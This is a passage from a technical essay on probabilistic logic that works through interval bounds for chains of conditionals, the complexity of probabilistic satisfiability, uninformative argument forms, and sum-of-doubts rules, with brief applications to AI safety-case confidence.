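The two readings can give different numbers when someone adds a judgement of independence, because Walley defines independence through betting rates and the other reading defines it separately for each candidate distribution. They can also differ when there are infinitely many conditions. Miranda explains that coherent conditional lower probabilities are then not always the lowest values of a family of exact conditional probabilities.

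In the rain and wet ground example, the interval is [0.36, 0.98] whether the premises are claims about long-run frequencies or betting rates. Suppose the ground gets wet on only 20 of the next 100 comparable days. This is strong evidence that at least one of the frequency claims is false. It does not show that the betting rates were false, but it is a reason to set new ones.

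## Working rule by rule along a chain of inferences

The rule-by-rule method goes one step at a time, much as people reason from rain to wet ground and then from wet ground to its consequences. It computes an interval for each intermediate conclusion and passes only that interval to the next step, so it needs only one-step formulas, such as those for modus ponens and "and", rather than a linear program.

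### How the lower bound falls along a chain

Suppose that four conditionals each have a probability of at least 0.9: if it rains, the ground gets wet; if the ground is wet, the garden path is slippery; if the path is slippery, the postman skips the house; and if he skips the house, a letter is late. Suppose also that rain has a probability of at least 0.4.

Under the conditional probability reading, each modus ponens step multiplies the lower bound by 0.9, so after n links it is 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ. Under the material reading, each step subtracts 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so after n links the lower bound is 0.4 − 0.1n, or 0 if that is negative.

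| Links | Conclusion | Lower bound, conditional probability | Lower bound, material conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It rains | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | The ground gets wet | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| 2 | The path is slippery | 0.324 | 0.2 |
| 3 | The postman skips the house | 0.292 | 0.1 |
| 4 | The letter is late | 0.262 | 0 |

The material bound reaches 0 at the fourth link because the doubts then add up to 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 = 1, so every possible case can contain a false premise. For example, it could stay dry with probability 0.6 and the chain could break at each of the four links with probability 0.1, so that the letter is never late. The conditional probability reading rules out this distribution. The postman skips the house with probability 0.1 and the letter is always on time when he does, so the probability of a late letter given a skipped house is 0 instead of at least 0.9. Under that reading the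 lower bound never reaches 0, although after ten links it is only about 0.14.

If each link also has an upper probability of 0.95, the upper bound under the conditional probability reading rises towards 1, from 0.98 for wet ground to 0.985 for the late letter. It rises because the lower bound on the preceding statement falls along the chain, which leaves more room for some other cause.

In this chain, the rule-by-rule method gives the same bounds as the whole-set method. If a distribution over rain and wet ground and another over wet ground and the slippery path agree on the probability of wet ground, they can always be joined into one. To join them, we split the first distribution's probability for each combination of rain and ground between slippery and safe paths, in the proportions that the second gives for that state of the ground. The joined distribution satisfies every premise that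 either of the two satisfied. The premises about rain therefore affect the path only through P(W), so the next step needs only the interval for P(W). Lukasiewicz (1999), in *Probabilistic Deduction with Conditional Constraints over Basic Events*, uses the same construction to prove that certain larger sets of conditionals are always consistent.

### Two conclusions from the same rain

The method loses information when two intermediate conclusions depend on the same premise. Suppose rain is certain to wet both the road and the roof, and the probability of rain is at least 0.4. Then the probability that both get wet is also at least 0.4. Working rule by rule gives a lower bound of 0.4 for the road and 0.4 for the roof, but combining these two bounds without using the shared premise gives a lower bound of 0 for both getting wet.

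If rain has probability at least 0.4 and always wets both the road and the roof, then the probability that both are wet is at least 0.4. Working rule by rule gives a weaker bound. The interval for the road being wet is [0.4, 1], and so is the interval for the roof being wet. The Fréchet bound for "and" then gives a lower limit of max(0, 0.4 + 0.4 − 1) = 0.

The Fréchet bound has to allow for a distribution in which only the road is wet with probability 0.4, only the roof is wet with probability 0.4, and neither is wet with probability 0.2. This distribution fits the two intervals but not the premises, because it leaves no case in which it could be raining. The rule-by-rule method subtracts the 0.6 doubt about rain twice, once for the road and once for the roof, although both doubts come from the same possibility that it isn't raining.

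The same kind of loss occurs with Ellsberg's urn, where separate intervals for blue and yellow leave out that their probabilities add up to 2/3. The loss remains when rain becomes likely. If P(R) is at least 0.7, the rule-by-rule method gives 0.4 and the right answer is 0.7.

Changing the order of the steps avoids the loss. Suppose each conditional has a probability of at least 0.9 instead of 1. Inferring separately that the road and the roof get wet gives each a lower bound of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Combining these gives 0.36 + 0.36 − 1, which is negative, so the lower bound is again 0. But the And rule of System P first combines the two conditionals into "if it rains, the road and the roof both get wet", with a probability of at least 0.8. One modus ponens step then gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, because this order uses the probability of rain only once. Under the material reading, the same order gives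 0.4 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.2. The bounds of 0.32 and 0.2 are both tight.

### Reaching a conclusion by several routes

Frisch and Haddawy built a deduction system of 32 rules around this idea. Some of their rules combine conditionals before using them, as above. Another, the multiple derivation rule, intersects the intervals that different derivations give for the same statement. If every rule is correct, the probability must lie in each of those intervals, and so in their intersection.

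Their simplest example can be put in terms of the weather. Rain is certain to wet the ground, and wet ground is certain to make the path slippery. The probability of rain is 0.2, and the probability of a slippery path is 0.6. Reasoning forwards from rain gives wet ground the interval [0.2, 1], and reasoning backwards from the path gives it [0, 0.6]. The intersection of these intervals, [0.2, 0.6], is tight.

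A longer example uses material conditionals to bound the probability that it rains and the path is slippery. The probability of rain is at least 0.8, and the probability that the postman skips the house is in [0.2, 0.4]. The conditional "if it rains, the ground gets wet" has a probability in [0.8, 0.9], "if the ground is wet, the path is slippery" has a probability of at least 0.9, and "if the path is slippery, the postman skips the house" has a probability in [0.6, 0.8].

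| Step | Statement | Derived from | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The path is slippery | The two premises about the postman | [0.2, 0.8] |
| 2 | Rain and a slippery path | Step 1 and the probability of rain | [0, 0.8] |
| 3 | Rain and wet ground | The probability of rain and the first conditional | [0.6, 0.9] |
| 4 | Rain, wet ground and a slippery path | Step 3 and the second conditional | [0.5, 0.9] |
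| 5 | Rain and a slippery path | Step 4 | [0.5, 1] |
| 6 | Rain and a slippery path | Steps 2 and 5, intersected | [0.5, 0.8] |

The final interval is tight. Its upper bound comes from what the person knows about the postman and its lower bound from what they know about rain, so neither line of inference could have produced the interval alone.

Someone who stops after step 2 has a wide but correct interval, and further steps can only narrow it. Frisch and Haddawy call a procedure with this property "anytime deduction". The table is also a proof, which a person can read line by line to find the premise responsible if the result looks wrong.

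The system can also form new statements as it goes, such as "rain and a slippery path". An earlier program, Quinlan's INFERNO, passed probability intervals through a fixed network of statements and could bound only those statements. To bound "road and roof both wet", it would have needed that statement in the network from the start.

But nobody has shown that the 32 rules always find the tight interval. Frisch and Haddawy prove that they do for a narrow class of problems, in which every conditional is certain and links simple statements without "and" or "or". The proof sets each statement's probability to the lower bound that the rules derive for it, and arranges the statements so that whenever one is true, every statement at least as probable is true too. If rain is certain to wet the ground, the rules make the lower bound for wet ground at least as high as that for rain. The ground is therefore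 wet whenever it rains, and the conditional holds. For uncertain conditionals with conclusions like "road and roof both wet", Frisch and Haddawy only conjecture that the rules are enough.

### A contradiction that the derivation misses

Another of Frisch and Haddawy's examples has the same structure as the road-and-roof example, plus two premises that put an upper bound on the conclusion's probability. Its statements are letters, which could describe a roofer who tends to stay at home when things are wet. The conditionals are again material.

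| Premise | Interval |
|---|---|
| It rains | [0.6, 1] |
| If it rains, the road gets wet | [0.8, 0.9] |
| If it rains, the roof gets wet | [0.9, 1] |
| If the road is wet, the roofer stays at home | [0.5, 0.8] |
| If the roof is wet, the roofer stays at home | [0.8, 0.9] |
| The roofer stays at home | [0, 0.2] |

The direct route gives [0.4, 0.9] for a wet road and [0.5, 1] for a wet roof, and therefore [0, 0.9] for both being wet. (The paper prints [0, 0.8], which doesn't follow from its own rules.) Combining the two conditionals about rain first gives [0.7, 0.9] for "if it rains, both get wet". Together with the probability of rain, this raises the lower bound for both being wet from 0 to 0.3.

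The premises about the roofer give the upper bound. "If both are wet, the roofer stays at home" is at least as probable as "If the roof is wet, the roofer stays at home", so its probability is at least 0.8. The probability that both are wet and the roofer is at work is therefore at most 0.2. The probability that the roofer is at home is also at most 0.2, so the probability that both are wet is at most 0.4. Intersecting the intervals from the different routes gives [0.3, 0.4], which Frisch and Haddawy present as the tight answer.

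However, the six premises can't all be true. The premises about rain make the probability of a wet roof at least 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5. The premises about the roofer make it at most 0.4, by the argument just used for "both wet". No distribution satisfies both limits, so the credal set is empty and there is no tight interval. The derivation doesn't reveal the conflict because it never intersects the two intervals for the roof alone.

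If the upper bound on the probability that the roofer stays at home were 0.3, the premises would be consistent, and the same routes would give the tight interval [0.3, 0.5].

Haddawy and Frisch presented the first version of their system in *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (1987). They pointed out that if two intervals derived for the same statement do not overlap, the premises are inconsistent, but the procedure may never derive such a pair. *Correctness of Anytime Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (1997) shows that the procedure can give incorrect results when the premises are inconsistent, and that it has no systematic way of checking for this. The paper proposes testing consistency by linear programming first, then using the rules to justify the bounds. The method in *An Anytime Deduction Algorithm for the Probabilistic Logic and Entailment Problems* (2006) works through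 a series of subsets of the premises, narrowing its intervals until they either show a contradiction or enclose the tight answer.

### The cost of using every premise at once

Linear programming avoids both problems because it detects every inconsistency of this kind and gives tight bounds for any set of premises. But it needs one unknown for each possible case, and there can be about a million cases with 20 statements and about 10¹⁵ with 50, which is too many to write down.

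Better bookkeeping can't remove the difficulty in general. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that deciding whether a set of probabilities is consistent is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem remains NP-complete even if each premise is about a single statement or an "or" of two, like "not-R or W", although this restriction makes checking consistency easy when no probabilities are involved.

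Their proof translates a map-colouring problem into probabilities. The task is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points have the same colour. For each point, the statements "this point is red", "this point is green" and "this point is blue" are given a probability of 1/3 each. The proof also treats it as certain that no point has two colours and that connected points never have the same colour.

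If some distribution satisfies these constraints, each point's three colours are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to 1, so every case with positive probability gives each point exactly one colour and is a valid colouring. Conversely, rotating the colours of a valid colouring produces two more, and giving each of the three a probability of 1/3 produces a distribution that satisfies the constraints. A fast method for checking consistency would therefore also be a fast method for colouring networks, a problem known to be hard.

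Lukasiewicz adapted the proof to show that finding the tight interval is just as hard even when every premise is a conditional probability linking two simple statements, like P(W|R).

Not every problem is as hard as the worst case, and the solutions are short. Georgakopoulos and colleagues note that if any distribution satisfies m exact premises, then one exists that gives positive probability to at most m + 1 possible cases. In the rain example, the distributions that reached the bounds needed only two or three of the four cases. The hard part is finding which cases are needed.

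Column generation finds the cases needed to compute a bound without listing the rest. It first solves the problem for a small selection of cases, which gives a provisional bound and a stake on each premise, as in the betting version of the calculation. It then looks for a case outside the selection in which those stakes fail to guarantee the bound. If it finds one, it adds that case to the selection and repeats the calculation. If there is none, the bound is tight for all the cases. Searching for a failing case is a hard problem, but a quick approximate search is usually enough until the last round.

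Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues (1999), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities*, report solving problems this way with up to 500 statements and no conditional probabilities. In their earlier experiments, a problem with 200 statements, 20 of them conditional, took about half an hour on a workstation of the time. Finger and De Bona's algorithm, in *A Logic Based Algorithm for Solving Probabilistic Satisfiability*, checks consistency differently. It turns each round into an ordinary logic problem without probabilities and passes it to a program built for such problems.

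Lukasiewicz objects that linear programming generally gives no useful explanation of how a conclusion was reached. That seems a little harsh, since the stakes show exactly which premises a bound depends on, and anyone can check the stakes. But they don't show the steps from rain to wet ground to a slippery path, as the table does. The 1997 proposal to check by linear programming and explain by rules seems the better arrangement for premises that someone may need to dispute or revise.

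### Premises that form a tree

For some arrangements of premises, rules give tight bounds with little computation. Lukasiewicz studied trees, in which statements are linked in pairs and no path of links returns to its starting point. Linking rain to the road and to the roof makes a small tree, and a chain is a tree without branches. Each link has two intervals, one for each direction, such as P(W|R) and P(R|W), and their lower ends must be above 0. The premises don't assume independence.

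The second direction is necessary for conclusions that are themselves conditional. Suppose that P(W|R) and the probability of a slippery path given wet ground are both 0.9, and we want the probability of a slippery path given rain. Take 100 rainy days, of which 90 have wet ground. If half of all wet days are rainy, there are 180 wet days, and on 18 of them the path isn't slippery. All 18 could be rainy, which leaves at least 90 − 18 = 72 rainy days with a slippery path, so the lower bound is 0.72. If only a tenth of wet days are rainy, there are 900 wet days, and on 90 of them the path isn't slippery. Those could be the 90 rainy days with wet ground, so the lower bound is 0.

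In general, if P(W|R) = u, P(R|W) = v, and the next link, from W to its conclusion, has probability a, then the lower bound on the probability of that conclusion given R is u(1 − (1 − a)/v), or 0 if that is negative.

Lukasiewicz's method starts at the ends of the branches and works inwards. At each branching it combines bounds that are all conditional on the shared statement, as the And rule did for the road and the roof given rain. It therefore never counts uncertainty about that statement twice. The computation needed for the lower bounds grows only in proportion to the number of statements.

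Upper bounds are harder to compute because the largest value can occur when a premise's probability is inside its interval instead of at an end. Lukasiewicz finds them with a special linear program. For one tree with nine statements, his program has 10 unknowns and 72 constraints, while the usual program has 512 unknowns and 34 constraints.

In an example about university students, the estimates imply that a student who works with books succeeds with a probability of at least 0.90, and one who spends time on hobbies with a probability between 0.30 and 0.46. For a student who interviews the professors, the interval is [0, 1], even though such students nearly always become well informed and well-informed students succeed with a probability of 0.6 to 0.7. At most a tenth of well-informed students have interviewed a professor, so the ones who have could all fail or all succeed.

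*Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) extends the manageable cases from trees to premises that are close to trees. It divides the statements into small overlapping groups, gives each group its own set of case probabilities, and requires neighbouring groups to agree on the statements they share. The separate distributions can then be joined into one, as with rain, wet ground and the path. A chain of 20 links has 21 statements and about two million possible cases, but splitting it into pairs leaves only 80 unknowns. The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the largest group, so a long list of premises is manageable if its statements fit into small groups. Few connections per statement don't guarantee small groups, because in a square grid each statement has at most four neighbours, but the largest group has to grow with the grid.

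### Fast approximations and recent solvers

A faster rule isn't always worth using. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) tested one on chains in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*. Belief functions represent an interval by assigning some of the probability to "either outcome". If the probability of rain is in [0.4, 0.6], 0.4 goes to rain, 0.4 to no rain and 0.2 to "rain or no rain", without specifying which.

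Suppose the ground gets wet with a probability of at least 0.9 if it rains and at least 0.5 if it doesn't. The tight lower bound for wet ground is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. The formula for belief functions multiplies the two lower bounds for the unspecified part, where taking the smaller one would be enough, and gives

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.65.

The loss is small here, but it recurs at every link and can be larger for statements with more than two possible values. Sangalli and colleagues conclude that the intervals are often too wide to be useful outside specific settings. For chains there is little reason to accept the loss, since the exact calculation is also fast.

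*Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods. Datalog is a programming language in which a program consists of facts and "if" rules. The paper's version, Praline, accepts uncertain facts whose dependence on each other is only partly known. In one example, the task is to find the probability that a route exists from point 1 to point 7 in a network with uncertain links. Both possible routes begin with the link from 1 to 2, so treating them as unrelated would repeat the mistake with the road and the roof. The answer also depends on how often two later links exist together. The program's facts limit how often this happens but don't determine it exactly, so the result is an interval, [0.34, 0.42].

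Praline first works out which facts make each other more or less likely. It then passes intervals from rule to rule, using this information to keep them narrow. Finally, it solves small optimisation problems to narrow the result until each end is within a chosen distance of the tightest possible bound. Wang and colleagues tested it on 30 programs, some with hundreds of thousands of facts, and report accurate bounds even for the large ones. Turning off any one of the three stages made it noticeably slower or less precise.

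## When the interval tells you nothing

Working rule by rule can produce [0, 1] because a step has dropped a connection between two statements, as happened with the road and the roof. In that case, the whole-set method gives a narrower interval. If the whole-set method also returns [0, 1], the premises are consistent with every possible probability for the conclusion, and only another premise can narrow the interval.

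### Valid forms that constrain nothing

The hypothetical syllogism chains two conditionals. From "if it rains, the ground gets wet" and "if the ground is wet, the sprinkler is on", we can infer "if it rains, the sprinkler is on". This inference is valid in classical logic. Suppose a gardener who never runs the sprinkler in the rain keeps a record for 100 days.

| Days | Rain | Wet ground | Sprinkler on |
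|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | yes | no |
| 45 | no | yes | yes |
| 50 | no | no | no |

The probability of wet ground given rain is 1, and the probability that the sprinkler is on given wet ground is 45/50, or 0.9. But the probability that the sprinkler is on given rain is 0. If the gardener had run it on all five rainy days and on 40 of the other wet days, the first two probabilities would be the same, but the probability that the sprinkler is on given rain would be 1. So the first two probabilities, taken as premises, give the conclusion the interval [0, 1].

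Raising the 0.9 to 0.99 or 0.999 doesn't help, because rain could be so rare that every rainy day is still an exception. Under the material reading, "if it rains, the sprinkler is on" has probability 0.95 in this record, but only because 95 of the days are dry.

In 1965 Adams objected to such inferences with an example about two election candidates, Brown and Smith. Smith will retire if Brown wins, and Brown will win if Smith dies before polling day. Chaining these two conditionals gives the absurd conclusion that Smith will retire if he dies before polling day. Adams's diagnosis also works as a test for such inferences. Would you still assert the premises if you learned that the "if" part of the conclusion was true? Someone who learns that Smith has died will withdraw the claim that Smith will retire if Brown wins, and a gardener who sees rain will withdraw the claim that wet ground means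 a sprinkler has been on.

Two other valid forms fail the same test. One is strengthening the antecedent, for example by adding "and the cover is on" to "if it rains". The other is contraposition, which goes from "if it rains, the ground gets wet" to "if the ground stays dry, it hasn't rained". In both cases, the conclusion is about days that could all be exceptions to the premise.

Pfeifer and Kleiter call an argument form probabilistically informative if some probabilities for its premises give the conclusion an interval narrower than [0, 1]. Both valid and invalid forms can be informative or uninformative.

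| | Informative | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Modus ponens, modus tollens | Hypothetical syllogism, strengthening the premise, contraposition |
| **Invalid** | Affirming the consequent, denying the antecedent | "It will rain, so the ground will get wet", with no "if" premise |

### The premises that restore a bound

The hypothetical syllogism becomes informative once rain has a high enough minimum probability. Let S mean that the path is slippery, and suppose P(R) is at least 0.4, P(W|R) is at least 0.9 and P(S|W) is at least 0.8. We want the lower bound on P(S|R).

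Rainy days with wet ground are all slippery except for those that are exceptions to the premise about wet ground, so

P(R and S) ≥ P(R and W) − P(W and not-S).

Write r for P(R) and c for P(W|R). Then P(R and W) is rc. The exceptions make up at most a fifth of wet days, and P(W) is at most rc + 1 − r, which it reaches when the ground is wet on every rainless day. So P(W and not-S) is at most 0.2(rc + 1 − r). Substituting this and dividing by r gives

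P(S|R) ≥ 0.8c − 0.2(1 − r)/r.

The right side increases with both c and r, so its minimum is 0.72 − 0.3 = 0.42, at c = 0.9 and r = 0.4. An example with 100 days, 40 of them rainy, shows that this bound is tight. The ground is wet on 36 of the rainy days and on all 60 others, which makes 96 wet days. A fifth of these, 19.2, are not slippery, and all of them could be rainy. That leaves 16.8 slippery days out of 40 rainy ones, or 0.42.

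The minimum probability of rain ensures that at least 36 of 96 wet days are rainy, so there are too few exceptions to include every rainy day. As rain becomes less probable, the bound drops quickly.

| Lower probability of rain | Lower bound on P(S\|R) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 |

The bound reaches 0 when the lower probability of rain is about 0.22. Lukasiewicz found the interval [0, 1] for students who interview their professors for the same reason.

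A person can also replace one of the premises. If the path is slippery with probability at least 0.8 given both rain and wet ground, the Cut rule gives P(S|R) a lower bound of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even if we don't know how often it rains. Gilio derived the exact bounds for this rule. In the gardener's record, the corresponding premise about the sprinkler is false, because the sprinkler is never on when rain has wetted the ground.

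The missing premise in the cover example is how often the cover is on when it rains. Gilio's bound for Cautious Monotonicity shows how often it has to be on for the lower bound to be above 0. If P(W|R) is 0.9, the ground stays dry on a tenth of rainy days. If the cover is on for half of the rainy days, the ground is wet on at least 0.8 of the days with the cover on. If the cover is on for a tenth of rainy days or fewer, the ground could be dry on all of the days with the cover on, so the lower bound is 0.

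Contraposition needs a minimum probability for dry ground, like the 0.8 in the earlier calculation where dry ground was the observation. A minimum probability for rain doesn't help, because the ground could still be wet on every rainless day.

### Adding up the doubts

A long list of premises can leave a conclusion without support even when each premise is nearly certain. Adams's rule says that the doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument (1 minus its lower probability) is at most the sum of the doubts about its premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patrick Suppes first established this rule in 1966.

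If the argument is valid, the conclusion can be false only in possible cases where at least one premise is false. The probability of those cases is at most the sum of the premises' doubts, because that sum counts each case at least once. This proof uses little more than the principle that the probabilities of a set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities add up to 1, which Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, presents as the fundamental principle of probability.

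The doubts about twenty premises with probability 0.95 add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the rule guarantees nothing about the conclusion. If the argument needs every premise and the premises are consistent, no better guarantee is possible. There could be twenty cases with probability 0.05 each, where exactly one premise is false in each case, a different one each time. Each premise then has probability 0.95, but the conclusion can be false in all twenty cases and so have probability 0.

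In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 will lose" has probability 0.999, and so does the same statement about every other ticket. Together these statements entail that no ticket will win, which is false.

Adams and Levine conclude in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that if each premise has doubt ε, a person who wants any guarantee must either use fewer than about 1/ε premises or reason with enough redundancy that the conclusion still holds if a few of them are false. In their example, 629 of the 1,000 people in a telephone survey say that they are Democrats. If every answer is true, exactly 629 are Democrats, but a single wrong answer can make that conclusion false. "At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer, because it is false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong.

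A refined version of the rule shows how much safer the conclusion is. It multiplies each premise's doubt by a weight, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group that contains the premise and is just large enough to break the argument if removed. A group counts only if removing part of it would leave the argument intact, and a premise that belongs to no such group has a weight of 0. In the survey, these groups have 30 members, so each of the 629 answers has a weight of 1/30, while the answers from non-Democrats have a weight of 0. If each answer has a doubt of 0.01, the doubt about "at least 600" is at most 629 × 0.01/30, or about 0.21. Without the weights, the 629 doubts would add up to 6.29, and the rule would guarantee nothing.

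None of this assumes that errors are independent. If each answer has a doubt of 0.03, the weighted rule allows a doubt of up to 0.63 about "at least 600", but the doubt would be about 0.01 if errors were independent. Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption, which a person learns about the world and can't get from logic. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" when it is formally valid but gets all its support from that assumption.

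The sum rule applies to premises that are true or false in every possible case. Adams and Levine exclude conditionals read as conditional probabilities, because the rule can fail for them. In the gardener's record, the doubts about the two premises were 0 and 0.1, but the doubt about the conclusion was 1. The sum of doubts is still a safe estimate for the rules of System P, but not for every argument form that is valid in classical logic.

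### Degradation

Including more conditions in an "if" premise can also widen an interval. Suppose that n statements E₁ to Eₙ have known probabilities, and that H has probability β given that all of them are true. Wallmann and Kleiter give the bounds for this generalized modus ponens. Let σ be the lowest possible probability that all n statements are true, from the earlier formula for "and". Then

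P(H) lies in [βσ, βσ + 1 − σ].

The interval's width is 1 − σ. σ falls with every added statement that is less than certain, so the interval usually widens as the list grows, and it eventually becomes [0, 1]. Wallmann and Kleiter call this widening "degradation".

A flooded lawn can illustrate their numbers. Rain has probability 0.9, a blocked drain 0.8 and soft soil 0.95, and the lawn floods with probability 0.8 if all three occur. Then σ is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.95 − 2 = 0.65, and the probability of a flood is in [0.52, 0.87]. If we add a fourth condition, that a cover is on, with probability 0.8, and the lawn floods with probability only 0.1 when all four hold, σ falls to 0.45 and the interval becomes [0.045, 0.595].

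The fourth condition increased the interval's width from 0.35 to 0.55, and replacing 0.8 with 0.1 shifted the interval down. If the probability of a flood had stayed at 0.8 under all four conditions, the interval would have been [0.36, 0.91], which contains the original one.

The two calculations don't show that the cover made the person's information worse, because the second leaves out the premise that the lawn floods with probability 0.8 under the first three conditions. It has to leave this out because the two lists of premises contradict each other. In the second list, all four conditions hold with probability at least 0.45 and the lawn then stays unflooded with probability 0.9, so the first three conditions hold without a flood with probability at least 0.405. In the first list, those three conditions hold with probability at most 0.8 and the lawn then stays unflooded with probability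 0.2, so the same combination has a probability of at most 0.16. Anyone who accepts the figures for the cover must give up an earlier premise.

Adding consistent premises while keeping the old ones never widens the interval, because each premise can only remove distributions from the credal set. Wallmann and Kleiter prefer to do more than combine all the premises, because the added ones may have no effect. Suppose rain has probability 0.7 and the ground gets wet with probability 0.8 if it rains, which gives [0.56, 0.86] for wet ground. Adding that wind has probability 0.8, and that the ground gets wet with probability 0.8 given rain and wind, leaves this interval unchanged. Without the premise about wet ground given rain, the remaining premises would give [0.4, 0.9].

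Wallmann and Kleiter would expect the more specific information to pull the bounds towards 0.4 and 0.9. That seems mistaken, because the person doesn't know that it will be windy, so the premise about rain and wind doesn't describe tomorrow any better than the one about rain. It only adds a fact that is consistent with everything the first two premises allow.

Adding conditions doesn't always degrade the interval. For modus tollens, the lower bound can rise or fall. In Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after evidence, a strong clue can narrow the interval. In one of Wallmann and Kleiter's examples, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.9, and after two nearly uninformative clues the interval is about [0.898, 0.899]. A third clue, which appears 98 times in 100 if the hypothesis is true and once in 1,000 if it is false, moves the interval to just below 1 and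 shrinks its width to 0.000025.

Clues that each favor a hypothesis can together leave its probability anywhere in [0, 1]. Suppose each of ten clues appears nine times in ten when it rains and eight times in ten when it doesn't. Seeing all ten still leaves the probability of rain in [0, 1], because the premises don't determine how often the clues appear together. Some clue could be missing every time it rains, in which case seeing all ten would rule out rain. Or some clue could be missing every time it doesn't rain, and then seeing all ten would make rain certain.

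### The sum rule in safety arguments

Engineers use the sum of doubts to assess safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied it to part of an argument about the misuse of an AI system for cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It rested on seven components. Three had illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, so their doubts alone added up to 0.7. The doubts about the other four brought the total above 1, so the guaranteed confidence in the claim was 0. Multiplying the seven probabilities gave 0.2.

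To reach an overall confidence of 0.95, each of the seven components would need a confidence of about 0.993 under either method, so the choice of method matters most when the components are doubtful.

Only multiplication assumes independence, though Barrett and colleagues state that both methods do. The sum is a correct upper limit on doubt however the claims are related, and it is exact when no two of them can be false together. Independent claims can be false together, so the sum overstates the doubt for them.

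*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) bounds the probability that an AI agent breaks at least one of several obligations by adding the bounds for each, up to a maximum of 1, without assuming independence. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the sum of expected losses from different routes to harm as the safe bound on the total when their overlap is unknown. For two safeguards that fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, *R-BED* uses the Fréchet bounds to put the probability that both fail in [0, 0.1].

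Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, point out how quickly such bounds become uninformative. For m components that must all work, the guaranteed reliability is 0 once their average reliability is 1 − 1/m or less. For example, a system of four components that each work 75% of the time has a guaranteed reliability of 0. They also tested the usual alternative, assuming independence, on pairs of AI agents that worked in sequence. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed, so the independence assumption was badly wrong.

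Barrett and colleagues applied a method from Assurance 2.0, a framework for building safety cases. Its developers have since revised their approach. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a calculation whose result depends on how independent the parts of the argument are.

### Vacuous inputs and vacuous priors

A single premise with the interval [0, 1] can be enough to give the conclusion the interval [0, 1] too. In modus ponens, either premise can do this. The lower bound on P(W) is the product of the premises' lower bounds, so it is 0 if either of them is 0. The upper bound becomes 1 because if rain could have probability 0, the sprinkler could wet the ground every day, and if P(W|R) could be 1, the ground could be wet every day, rainy or dry.

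Other forms can still give an interval narrower than [0, 1] when one input is unknown. If rain has probability in [0.4, 0.6] and nothing is known about wind, "rain or wind" has the interval [0.4, 1] and "rain and wind" has [0, 0.6]. The quickest way to find out whether an unknown input matters is to recalculate the conclusion with that input set to 0 and then to 1.

A vacuous prior assigns a hypothesis the interval [0, 1] before any evidence arrives. Suppose a sensor reports rain with probability 0.99 when it is raining and 0.01 when it isn't. Each report of rain multiplies the odds on rain by 99, so three independent reports multiply them by 970,299. But the credal set for a vacuous prior includes a distribution in which the prior probability of rain is about one in nine million, and after three reports that distribution gives rain a probability of only about 0.1. Smaller priors give smaller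 posterior probabilities, so applying the generalised Bayes rule to the whole set returns [0, 1] after any number of reports.

Philosophers call this belief inertia, and some take it as a reason to reject [0, 1] as a description of ignorance. They argue that a person who knows nothing about the weather can surely learn about it from a reliable sensor, but someone with a vacuous prior can't. Defenders of [0, 1] reply that the sensor determines only how much the odds should change, so a conclusion about rain needs some starting point, though even a very cautious one is enough.

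| Reports of rain | Interval from a prior of [0, 1] | Interval from a prior of [0.001, 0.999] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | [0.001, 0.999] |
| 1 | [0, 1] | [0.09, 1.00] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [0.91, 1.00] |
| 3 | [0, 1] | [0.999, 1.00] |

The upper values in the last column are rounded and are slightly below 1. Most people who say they know nothing about the weather would still rule out that the chance of rain is one in nine million. The vacuous prior exaggerates their ignorance, as the inertia shows. Inertia is a more serious problem for hypotheses whose probability a person cannot estimate even to an order of magnitude.

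### Why [0, 1] is not 0.5

Replacing [0, 1] with its midpoint, 0.5, adds a definite claim with consequences of its own, even though 0.5 favors neither side. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair should give a probability of about 0.96 to getting between 40 and 60 heads in 100 tosses. If the coin could have any bias, that probability could be anything from 0 to about 0.96.

The number 0.5 also depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather might give rain 0.5 because it will either rain or not. By the same reasoning, snow and a completely dry day each get 0.5, and the three add up to 1.5 although at most one can happen. Giving each a third avoids the contradiction, but it makes "no rain" twice as probable as rain. Giving each the interval [0, 1] avoids both problems.

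A similar replacement occurs when people average over unknown premises. Pfeifer and Kleiter remark, from their averaged bounds, that if we know almost nothing about the premises, the conclusion gets the "guessing probability 0.5 in any argument form". That is right for modus ponens, where the average bounds are 0.25 and 0.75 and the midpoint is 0.5. But for modus tollens the average bounds are 0.5 and 1, so the midpoint is 0.75. These midpoints come from weighting all values equally, and the premises themselves still allow the conclusion any probability from 0 to 1.

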